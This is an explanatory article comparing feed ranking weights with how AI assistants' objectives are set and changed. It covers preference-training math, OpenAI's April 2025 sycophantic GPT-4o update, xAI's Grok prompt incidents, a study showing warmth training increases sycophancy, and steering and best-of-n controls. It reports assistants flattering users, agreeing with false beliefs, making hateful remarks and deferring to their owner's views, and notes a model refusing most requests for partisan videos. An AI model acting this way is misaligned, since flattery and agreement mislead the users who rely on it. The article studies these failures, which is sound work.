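A like also counted 0.5 in the 2023 formula, but a reply counted 13.5, so a reply has gone from being worth 27 likes to ten. X has replaced its prediction model since then, so we can't tell from these numbers alone how much the change affected feeds.

X's ranking weights multiply predicted probabilities, not actual reports and likes, and a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. Some readers had concluded from the new list that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added this explanation the next day. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012.

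An edit to a feed's ranking weights takes effect quickly. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a reply is worth 10, the same ratio as on X. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.6. Post B has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.3. If the platform then makes a reply worth 1 point too, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.21, and B ranks above A.

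| | Like at 1, reply at 10 | Like at 1, reply at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 |

Post A leads under the first setting and post B under the second. The order flips once the ranking weight of a reply drops below 2.5. Changing the weight requires no retraining, so it takes effect as soon as the software uses the new value.

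A platform that edits its ranking weights can only reweight actions that its model already predicts. If X wanted to favour posts that leave people better informed, it would first have to collect data on that and train a model to predict it. X says in its README that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature, so its matching of posts to users also depends mostly on trained parameters. The weights that set the trade-off between actions remain outside those parameters, so staff can still edit them.

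Choosing a better value can also take far longer than entering it, as it did when Facebook repeatedly cut the value of the angry emoji.

### What preference training does to the parameters

Preference training favours high-scoring replies but penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that the developer has already trained to imitate good answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard way of combining these aims. For a single conversation, training tries to maximise:

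average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The divergence measures how far the new probabilities of replies have moved from the old ones. If p(y) is the new probability of a reply y and p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, then:

divergence = sum over all replies of p(y) × ln(p(y) / p_ref(y))

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of separating.

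To find the best probabilities, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one reply to another. Adding probability to a reply y changes the objective at this rate:

r(y) − β × ln(p(y) / p_ref(y)) − β

Here r(y) is the reply's reward. If the rate were higher for one reply than for another, moving probability to the first would improve the objective. At the best solution no such move can help, so the rate must be the same for every reply. The final β is also the same for every reply, so the rest of the expression must equal some constant c:

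r(y) − β × ln(p(y) / p_ref(y)) = c

Solving for p(y) gives:

p(y) = p_ref(y) × e^((r(y) − c) / β)

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so p(y) is proportional to p_ref(y) × e^(r(y) / β). Under this rule, a faulty reward can make a rare reply common.

Suppose a user shows an assistant a poor business plan, and the assistant can give only two replies, one candid and one flattering. The reference model gives the candid reply 70% of the time. The reward model scores the candid reply 1 and the flattering reply 2, and β is 0.5.

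| Reply | Probability before training | Reward | Probability × e^(reward / 0.5) | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 1 | 5.17 | 0.24 |
| Flattering | 0.30 | 2 | 16.38 | 0.76 |

The assistant now flatters the user 76% of the time. That figure would be 54% if β were 1 and 96% if β were 0.25.

The developer then corrects the reward model so that candour scores 2 and flattery scores 1. The assistant still flatters users 76% of the time, because the software that answers them does not use the reward model.

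To change the replies, the developer has to train the model again, and the result depends on which model training starts from. Training from the original reference model lowers the chance of flattery to about 5%. If the developer starts from the flattering model and uses it as the new reference, the chance falls only to 30%, because the penalty keeps the assistant close to its flattering version.

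Suppose the developer had only removed flattery's advantage by giving both replies the same score. Further training from the flattering model would then leave the chance of a flattering reply at 76%, because any change would increase the divergence from that model without increasing the reward. On a feed, by contrast, removing the extra credit for replies immediately removes its effect on the score.

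### How real training differs from the formula

Training only approximates this result. Calculating the best probabilities exactly would require adding up a term for every possible reply, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating this total takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning instead uses a sample of the model's replies, so replies outside the sample don't directly influence training.

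The formula also treats each conversation separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training that makes the assistant more candid about business plans may also make it blunter about poems.

The reward model is also accurate only for replies similar to those it was trained on. Nie and colleagues think this is how version 12 of Meta's AI characters went wrong. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the divergence penalty helps keep the assistant within that range and also stops it from giving one high-scoring answer to everything. Developers have to find a suitable β by trial. In tests on two seven-billion-parameter models, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening the penalty generally improved performance, but only up to a point. The 76% in the example therefore shows the direction a faulty reward pushes a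 model, and a real model's figure could be higher or lower.

Some developers don't have a separate reward model to correct. Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. They show that this pursues the same objective, because anyone who knows the probabilities before and after training can work backwards to the rewards:

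difference in reward = β × (ln(p(y₁) / p_ref(y₁)) − ln(p(y₂) / p_ref(y₂)))

For the flattering and candid replies in the example, this gives 0.5 × (0.93 + 1.07) = 1, the difference between the original scores of 2 and 1. In a sense, then, the trained model and its reference model still contain the objective. But the difference of 1 appears only in how the two models' probabilities differ, and the trained model's probabilities depend on a very large number of parameters. There is no stored 1 that a developer using this method could change to −1, so they would have to change the examples and train the model again.

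### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a faulty objective in a major assistant is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI first published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. OpenAI writes that the choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the model's behaviour. This weighting is the closest thing an assistant has to a feed's ranking weights, but it takes effect only during training.

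The April update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI says a thumbs down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

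The result was worse than excessive compliments. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model generally did well on standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it did not require a sycophancy test before release. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

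The GPT-4o update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored its use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic update within days, but this did not fix the objective. It could restore the earlier version quickly because that model already existed, though users presumably lost any real improvements in the update as well. Keeping the improvements without the sycophancy would have required new training. In its first account, written after the rollback had begun, OpenAI said it was still testing fixes and revising how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

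OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, about one every ten weeks, and each involved new post-training. Meta updated its AI characters about every five weeks. These intervals include testing and decisions as well as training, and a careful platform also tests a new ranking weight before applying it to all users. The difference in speed between feeds and assistants is therefore smaller in practice than you would expect from comparing an edit to a number with retraining a model. But a platform that finds a mistake in a ranking weight can try another value the same day.

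OpenAI is the only source for most of this, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of the update with and without the new reward signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users make it plausible that the ratings contributed. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a technical outage, after finding the first account thin. The accounts are strong evidence of what OpenAI did and when, but weaker evidence of why the model changed.

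OpenAI also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a model's release, as it already did with other safety risks. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to what people noticed when talking with a model, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

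The most important of these promises was that OpenAI would block a release based on human judgment or indirect measurements, even if A/B tests looked good. This matters more for an assistant than for a feed, because the developer may have no quick way to correct the model after release except to go back to an older version. But OpenAI still decides when its testers' doubts are serious enough to block a release.

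### Side effects of a change

When a platform changes one ranking weight, it can calculate the immediate effect on every post:

change in score = change in ranking weight × predicted probability

In the example with two posts, reducing the value of a reply from 10 to 1 lowers post A's score by 0.45 and post B's by 0.09. The platform can run the same calculation on yesterday's predictions before showing anyone the new feed. X's design makes this easier because its ranking model estimates each post's probabilities independently of the other candidate posts. Later steps can still change the order, for example by separating similar posts.

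The platform can then run an A/B test of the new value. Antipov reports that some of X's settings for promoting new authors already differ between experimental groups. A platform cannot calculate from old predictions how people will respond to a change, as when political parties and publishers adapted to the high value Facebook gave comments.

An AI developer can't isolate the effect of a change as easily as a feed's developer can. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them in one model. It said each of the main changes in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. Their combined effect on the model's parameters was harder to predict than a sum of scores.

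Even a single change can affect traits that the developer wanted to leave alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by training five language models to sound warmer, from a small one with eight billion parameters to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to be friendlier and more empathetic, with the aim of keeping the content the same. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies.

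The researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's summary reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better guide to the typical effect.

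| Type of question | Increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The gap was larger when users seemed to need comfort. When users expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When users stated a false belief, it was 11 points higher. In one of the paper's examples, a sad user asked whether the Earth was flat and said they thought it was. The original model gently corrected them, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for the public, gives a medical example. Most models will say that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing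 an interesting response.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to avoid contradicting people along with a warm tone. The two often go together in human writing, so a model trained to imitate one may pick up the other.

They also checked several other explanations. The warm models' replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which suggests that training had not simply weakened their safeguards. To test whether any extra training would have had the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from three points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

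This makes warmth the likely cause, but Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The experiment also doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude loses accuracy whenever its developer makes it friendlier. The researchers trained the models only to imitate warm replies, while a developer can reward accuracy at the same time. OpenAI tries to do this by using several reward signals, but adding a new signal can weaken the effect of the others, as the company believes happened in April.

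A developer who ran only standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics would probably have missed the side effects and approved most of the warm models. On those tests, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

Other research has found that training a model on insecure computer code or bad advice can make it misbehave far beyond those subjects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, cites this work.

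Retraining can also have good side effects. Llama-70b, one of the models trained to be cold, became slightly more accurate, although its training concerned only style. A developer can't assume that changing one trait will damage the others or leave them alone, so it has to test the retrained model again, including on questions that seem unrelated to the change.

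## How much can be changed in an assistant without retraining it?

Retraining is slow and can alter traits that the developer meant to leave alone. But an assistant's replies depend on more than its parameters, including the text the model reads before answering, which of the developer's models answers, and how the software turns the model's calculations into words. A developer can change all of these while people are using the product. An assistant's objective is therefore less fixed than the comparison with ranking weights suggests, though some of these controls have much larger effects than others.

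### System prompts

Every word of a model's reply depends partly on the system prompt, so a developer can immediately affect every conversation by adding one sentence to it. The model follows that sentence because training rewarded it for following such instructions, so the training limits how well a prompt can work.

The best evidence of what a prompt can do comes from several incidents with Grok in 2025, described in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change once users pointed it out. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. According to the company statement in VentureBeat's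 *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation. xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

The July incident was worse. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally gave Grok old instructions. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames.

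xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions it blamed. The first told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, the second to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI said these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage the user, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

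xAI had therefore put something like an engagement objective into a live assistant with a few words, and those words apparently overrode some of Grok's training. But nobody outside xAI has seen the ablations, and the company had an interest in blaming a few lines of old code. It had also changed Grok's public prompt over the previous weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought Grok's training material, which includes posts on X, had contributed too.

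The New York Times tried to measure the effect of xAI's system prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions under versions used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the May prompt made Grok decline to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. A business version without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

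By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The Decoder says only that Grok still leaned left on those issues. Either way, xAI could not move all of Grok's answers in the direction Musk wanted. The test had only 41 questions, and a model can answer the same question differently each time, but the pattern is hard to explain without the prompts.

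Musk ran into the same limit. He wrote in a post that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model (reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). When users asked the next version, Grok 4, for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and tried to agree. xAI announced that it had adjusted the prompts in response (quoted in Willison, 2025). The new prompt included an instruction not to take preferences from the developers' public statements, along with a note that "a fix to the underlying model" was still to come (The Decoder, *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views*, 2025).

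Editing a prompt can be as quick as editing a ranking weight, but the effect is much harder to predict. A platform can calculate how a new weight would have changed yesterday's scores, but there is no similar calculation for adding the words "keep it engaging" to a prompt. xAI had to run experiments to find out which sentences in its own prompt had caused the trouble.

Developers can also edit a prompt to limit the harm from a bad update, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. Or they can add information to the prompt only when a conversation needs it. For example, OpenAI has a model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can read in a later conversation. But OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes carefully, so even this control needed some retraining.

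### Feeding clicks back through the prompt

A developer can go further and have software rewrite the model's input automatically, based on users' behaviour. *Generative Explore-Exploit* (2024), a paper from Amazon and LMU Munich, describes a system that suggests questions people might want to ask about a product or a Wikipedia article. GPT-4 writes five questions on a topic. After users have had a chance to click, the software drops the least popular question and shows GPT-4 how the earlier ones performed. GPT-4 then writes new questions, some similar to the most popular one and some on new subjects, and the cycle repeats fifteen times.

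Click rates rose consistently, although the model's parameters never changed. The paper also reports that systems that only imitated past successes did worse than those that kept exploring. However, GPT-4 itself simulated the users. When two human judges agreed on which of two questions would better suit a type of user, GPT-4 agreed with them 77% of the time, which made it a reasonable but imperfect substitute. In addition, the system wrote suggested questions, which are much shorter than an assistant's replies and easier to judge by a click.

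Meta follows a slower version of the same process when it uses predicted engagement to choose among system prompts that its employees write. In the most recent A/B tests that Li and colleagues at Meta report, engagement changed clearly in 33 of 78 comparisons between equally capable versions. A company can therefore change how much people use an assistant without making the model more capable. The comparisons mix new prompts with new checkpoints, so they don't show how much a prompt can achieve alone.

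### Choosing which model answers

Most AI companies run several models at once, and software called a router can select which one answers a message. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

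Some people who were attached to GPT-4o objected when the switching began. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement quoted by Willison that routing happened one message at a time, that the change was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. Users who don't ask may not know that a different model is answering them.

Routing lets a developer quickly apply different objectives to different conversations. Someone who wants help with a recipe can get a quick, chatty model, while someone in distress gets a more careful one. But the router has to detect distress first, and people don't always express it plainly. Routing also can't supply a quality that none of the available models has. If every model flatters people about their business plans, switching models won't help someone about to invest their savings in their plan.

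OpenAI used routing while it worked on improving the default model, and it could presumably keep both. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach the default model to recognise distress and respond better. By OpenAI's own measure, this reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%.

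Cost can also determine how much routing a company does. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. The article does not say whether this affected the routing of sensitive conversations.

A developer can also return everyone to an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Sometimes users can switch back themselves. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Switching back reliably removes faults that the new model introduced, but it brings back the old model's faults, and the old model eventually becomes unavailable.

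### Picking the best of several drafts

Best-of-n is the control that most resembles feed ranking. The model writes n drafts of a reply, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The drafts serve as the candidate pool, and the developer can replace the score used to rank them at any time.

If an assistant still flatters users about poor business plans 76% of the time after its developer has corrected the reward model, best-of-n sampling can use the corrected reward model to choose among n drafts of each answer. The user then gets flattery only if all n drafts are flattering, and the probability of that is 0.76ⁿ.

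| Drafts per reply | Chance that the user gets flattery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 1% |

Sixteen drafts almost eliminate flattery here because the model still writes a candid reply about a quarter of the time. If it did so only once in a thousand tries, sixteen drafts would include a candid one less than 2% of the time.

There is a general limit on how far best-of-n can move a model. Imagine ranking everything the model might write by its score, and let u be a reply's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere. For the best of n drafts to land at u, one draft must land there and the other n − 1 must land below it, so position u becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the replies that users would receive gives the divergence from the original model:

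divergence = ln n − (n − 1) / n

This formula gives the exact divergence when no two replies tie, and an upper bound otherwise. For 16 drafts, it gives about 1.8 nats (units of divergence based on natural logarithms). The best of 16 drafts is on average better than about 94% of what the model would have written. But the bound grows very slowly with the number of drafts. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 drafts, whereas training can move a model that far without increasing the computation needed for each reply.

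In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on political persuasion, using a reward model to choose among a model's drafts made the model more persuasive to real people. The method helped leading commercial models much less than openly available ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts differed less in persuasiveness or because the reward model was worse at telling them apart.

Best-of-n is also subject to the reward model's mistakes. The more drafts the software compares, the more likely it is to find one that scores high for a bad reason, such as its emojis, which Meta's reward model apparently overrated. Writing sixteen drafts also takes about sixteen times as much computation as writing one, and the user has to wait until the software has compared them. A company might accept this for a medical question but not for every request to rewrite an email.

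A company could just as easily use best-of-n to increase engagement. Meta's classifier estimates the chance that someone will return within six hours. It takes a conversation and a reply as input, so it could in principle score drafts as they are written, though Li and colleagues don't report that Meta does this. An assistant that chose its replies this way would have the same basic design as an engagement-ranked feed, and its developer could change the objective as quickly as a platform can.

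### Adjusting the strength of preference training

Developers have to choose how strongly preference training should change a model, and if they choose badly, they normally have to train it again. Tianlin Liu and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024). The software runs the trained model and the reference model side by side and blends their probabilities:

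blended probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 − λ) × (trained probability)^λ

The number λ sets the strength of the preference training's effect. At 0 the assistant behaves like the reference model, and at 1 it behaves like the trained one. If preference training worked exactly as its formula predicts, the blend's probabilities would be proportional to the reference model's probabilities multiplied by e^(λ × reward / β). Halving λ would therefore have the same effect as doubling β and training again.

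In the business-plan example, preference training raised the chance of flattery from 30% to 76%. At half strength:

candid: √(0.70 × 0.24) ≈ 0.41

flattering: √(0.30 × 0.76) ≈ 0.48

chance of flattery = 0.48 / (0.41 + 0.48) ≈ 0.54

The assistant now flatters 54% of the time. Turning the strength down to zero reduces this to 30%, but no lower. The method weakens the whole old objective without supplying a new one, so if the same training taught the model to refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty, the assistant will do less of that too.

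Setting λ to −1 would reduce flattery to about 5% in this example, the same as retraining from the reference model with a corrected reward. This works only because the example includes nothing but candour and flattery. A real reward also covers accuracy, clarity and safety, and a negative λ would push the assistant's replies away from all of them.

The software blends the probabilities of each next word, which only approximates blending the probabilities of whole replies. Running two models also takes roughly twice the computation of running one. Liu and colleagues suggest using the method partly to find a good strength quickly, so that the developer can then train a single model at that strength.

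### Steering with persona vectors

As a model reads and writes, it represents each word internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes those numbers directly while leaving the parameters alone. To find out what to change, researchers record the activations when the model shows a trait and again when it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction associated with the trait. At serving time the software adds a multiple of it at each step:

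new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Anthropic published a version of this in 2025, called persona vectors. The method starts with a plain English description of a trait, such as sycophancy, a tendency to make up facts, or "evil". A language model then writes pairs of opposing instructions and a set of questions, which are used to produce the two sets of activations. In tests on two openly available models with seven and eight billion parameters, subtracting the vector reduced the trait.

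Steering harder also lowered the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge, probably because the direction for a trait also carries other information that the model needs. The models lost less capability when the researchers applied the vector during training instead, pushing the model towards the bad trait so that its parameters didn't have to shift that way. This works well as a precaution, but it requires training the model.

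In January 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a method that intervenes only when a model's activations drift outside their normal range along a direction associated with being a helpful assistant. They found that it reduced harmful replies with little or no loss of capability. This looks more practical than steering every reply, but it keeps a model close to its usual character, so it won't help if that character is sycophantic.

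### Recommenders are becoming more like assistants

While these methods make assistants easier to change during use, some feeds are moving more of their objective into trained parameters. In 2025, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou described OneRec, a recommender that uses a single model instead of the separate systems that gather, score and sort posts in most feeds. The model reads a user's history and generates short codes, each standing for an existing video, much as a language model generates words. Kuaishou then uses reinforcement learning to make the model favour videos that score well on a reward.

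Part of that reward comes from another trained network, which learns to combine predictions of actions such as watching or liking into one score for each user. A conventional platform does this with ranking weights that its staff can edit. Kuaishou's engineers can still change the reward, but as with an assistant, they have to train the model on the new reward before its recommendations change. They can still filter videos before anyone sees them, because OneRec recommends videos that people have already uploaded.

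X's predictions come almost entirely from a trained transformer, but X has kept its editable ranking weights and, in a separate step, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Language models offer another way to control a feed, which is to describe its objective in words. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on YouTube. Automated accounts replayed the viewing histories of 97 Americans who had watched political videos, and YouTube showed 30 recommendations alongside each video. Language models then reordered these recommendations in 9,848 short viewing sessions.

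One prompt asked only for videos that matched the user's recent viewing. The other also asked the model to broaden the range of topics and political views, and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. Ghasemian and colleagues measured the chance that a problematic video would rank above a randomly chosen unproblematic one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking favours neither kind. The results below are for users with right-leaning histories, on whom the researchers focused because the data contained few problematic videos from the left.

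| Model | YouTube's order | Prompt asking only for a personal match | Prompt with added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Two of the three models moved extreme and conspiratorial videos up when asked only for a better personal match. With the added constraints, all three ranked these videos lower than YouTube had. The constraints also removed most of the first prompt's improvement in relevance, though the results remained at least as relevant as YouTube's order. The constraints didn't clearly make the top recommendations more politically varied than YouTube's.

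Nobody watched the reordered videos, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted them. The labels are also imperfect, since human reviewers confirmed only 62% of the software's "problematic" labels. But the differences between the models are large enough to matter. The same wording had a much stronger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-4o-mini. When a prompt asked for partisan videos, Sol refused 590 of 600 requests, apparently because of its training.

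A platform that ranks posts this way can describe goals that no ranking weight expresses, such as avoiding conspiratorial framing. But, as with an assistant, the effect of a written objective depends on how the particular model interprets it, and may change with the next model update.

### Who can change what

The company that runs an assistant can use every one of these controls. It can expect quick results when it can describe the behaviour it wants in a sentence and the model can already produce it, as with fewer emojis or shorter answers. The results of changing political slant are less predictable, as xAI found. A trait like sycophancy is even harder to change, because the model has to detect it in its own replies, and a model trained to flatter may rate its flattery as fair praise.

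Businesses that build products on somebody else's model have fewer options. They can write their own system prompt, choose among the available models, and generate several drafts and rank them by a score of their own. They usually can't steer a commercial model's activations or blend the model with its reference version, because the developer doesn't give them access to the activations or the reference version. They can steer an openly available model, and they can also blend it if the developer has released the reference version.

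Users can choose a model and write their own instructions. Someone who asks ChatGPT to criticise their plans harshly will probably get more criticism. But this mainly helps people who already suspect that an assistant is flattering them, and the developer's prompt and router can override users' choices.

Developers still need to know what to aim for when they use any of these controls. Best-of-n can apply a new objective to the next reply, but only if the developer has a model that can score replies against that objective. Developers can build a reward model that recognises flattery, but nobody has a reliable way to score a single reply by whether it will leave the user better off in six months. Without one, even a developer who can change the objective in a minute has to rely on ratings, return visits or a sentence in a prompt.

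## What is lost when nobody else sees the exchange?

A social media company that can't tell whether a post is misleading can learn something from the people who see it. They dispute the post in replies, report it, rate it and supply missing context. An assistant's reply usually has only one reader, who may have asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

Readers on a platform can challenge a misleading post within minutes. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, studied 1,841 misleading posts and the 2.2 million comments beneath them. They used a language model to pick out comments that challenged a post with reasons or evidence. Half of the posts had received one within about six minutes, and 99.4% had received one before anybody wrote an official fact-checking note. The researchers did not check whether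 each comment was right. All of these posts eventually received a note, so readers may be slower to challenge other misleading posts.

As a post spreads, it can harm more people, but somebody is also more likely to object. One correction beneath a misleading post can help all its readers. When an assistant misleads 10,000 people in separate conversations, each has to notice the mistake alone, and anyone who does has no way to warn the others. Law professor Michael Geist points out in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* that a chatbot doesn't expose an audience to harmful content, which was the Canadian bill's main concern. Yet a conversation can still seriously harm the one person in it.

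### How Community Notes finds agreement

X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, is the best-known use of bridging-based ranking. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

At first, Twitter showed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. The trouble with a simple vote is that a large group can approve a misleading note because it suits their side. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they developed at Twitter. It treats each rating, 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as the sum of four parts:

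predicted rating = baseline + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The baseline is how favourably people rate notes in general, and leniency is how much more generous one rater is than the rest. Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number, so the product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is positive when both are on the same side. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the software learns the viewpoints that best account for differences in how people vote, without being told anyone's politics.

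The software then looks for the values that make this total, added up over all ratings, as small as possible:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (baseline² + leniency² + quality²) + 0.03 × (rater viewpoint² + note viewpoint²)

The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the software attributes approval to quality only when shared viewpoints can't explain it.

Suppose ten people rate each of three notes. The baseline is 0.5, no rater is unusually lenient, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1 based on earlier ratings.

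| Note | Who found it helpful | Quality | Note viewpoint | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten raters, five from each side | 0.43 | 0 | Yes |
| B | The five raters on the + side, but not the five on the − side | 0 | 0.49 | No |
| C | All ten raters, every one from the + side | 0.08 | 0.41 | No |

X shows a note when its quality is at least 0.40. Notes A and C both have unanimous approval, and the old rule would have shown both. But the approval for C came from one side, so the formula attributes most of it to viewpoint.

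*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same formula and threshold four years later. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still represents each viewpoint with a single number, which can capture one main divide between raters but not several.

The formula can't do the same for an assistant's reply that only one person has rated. A thumbs up might mean that the reply was good, the user is lenient or the reply matched what the user already believed. The user's other ratings could help estimate leniency. But without ratings from people with other viewpoints, the software can't separate the reply's quality from its appeal to this user. Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than five ratings. In practice, a note on X now needs about ten before it can appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling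 Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

The method works on AI-written text as long as many people rate the same text. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, in which a language model drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it.

### How well the notes work

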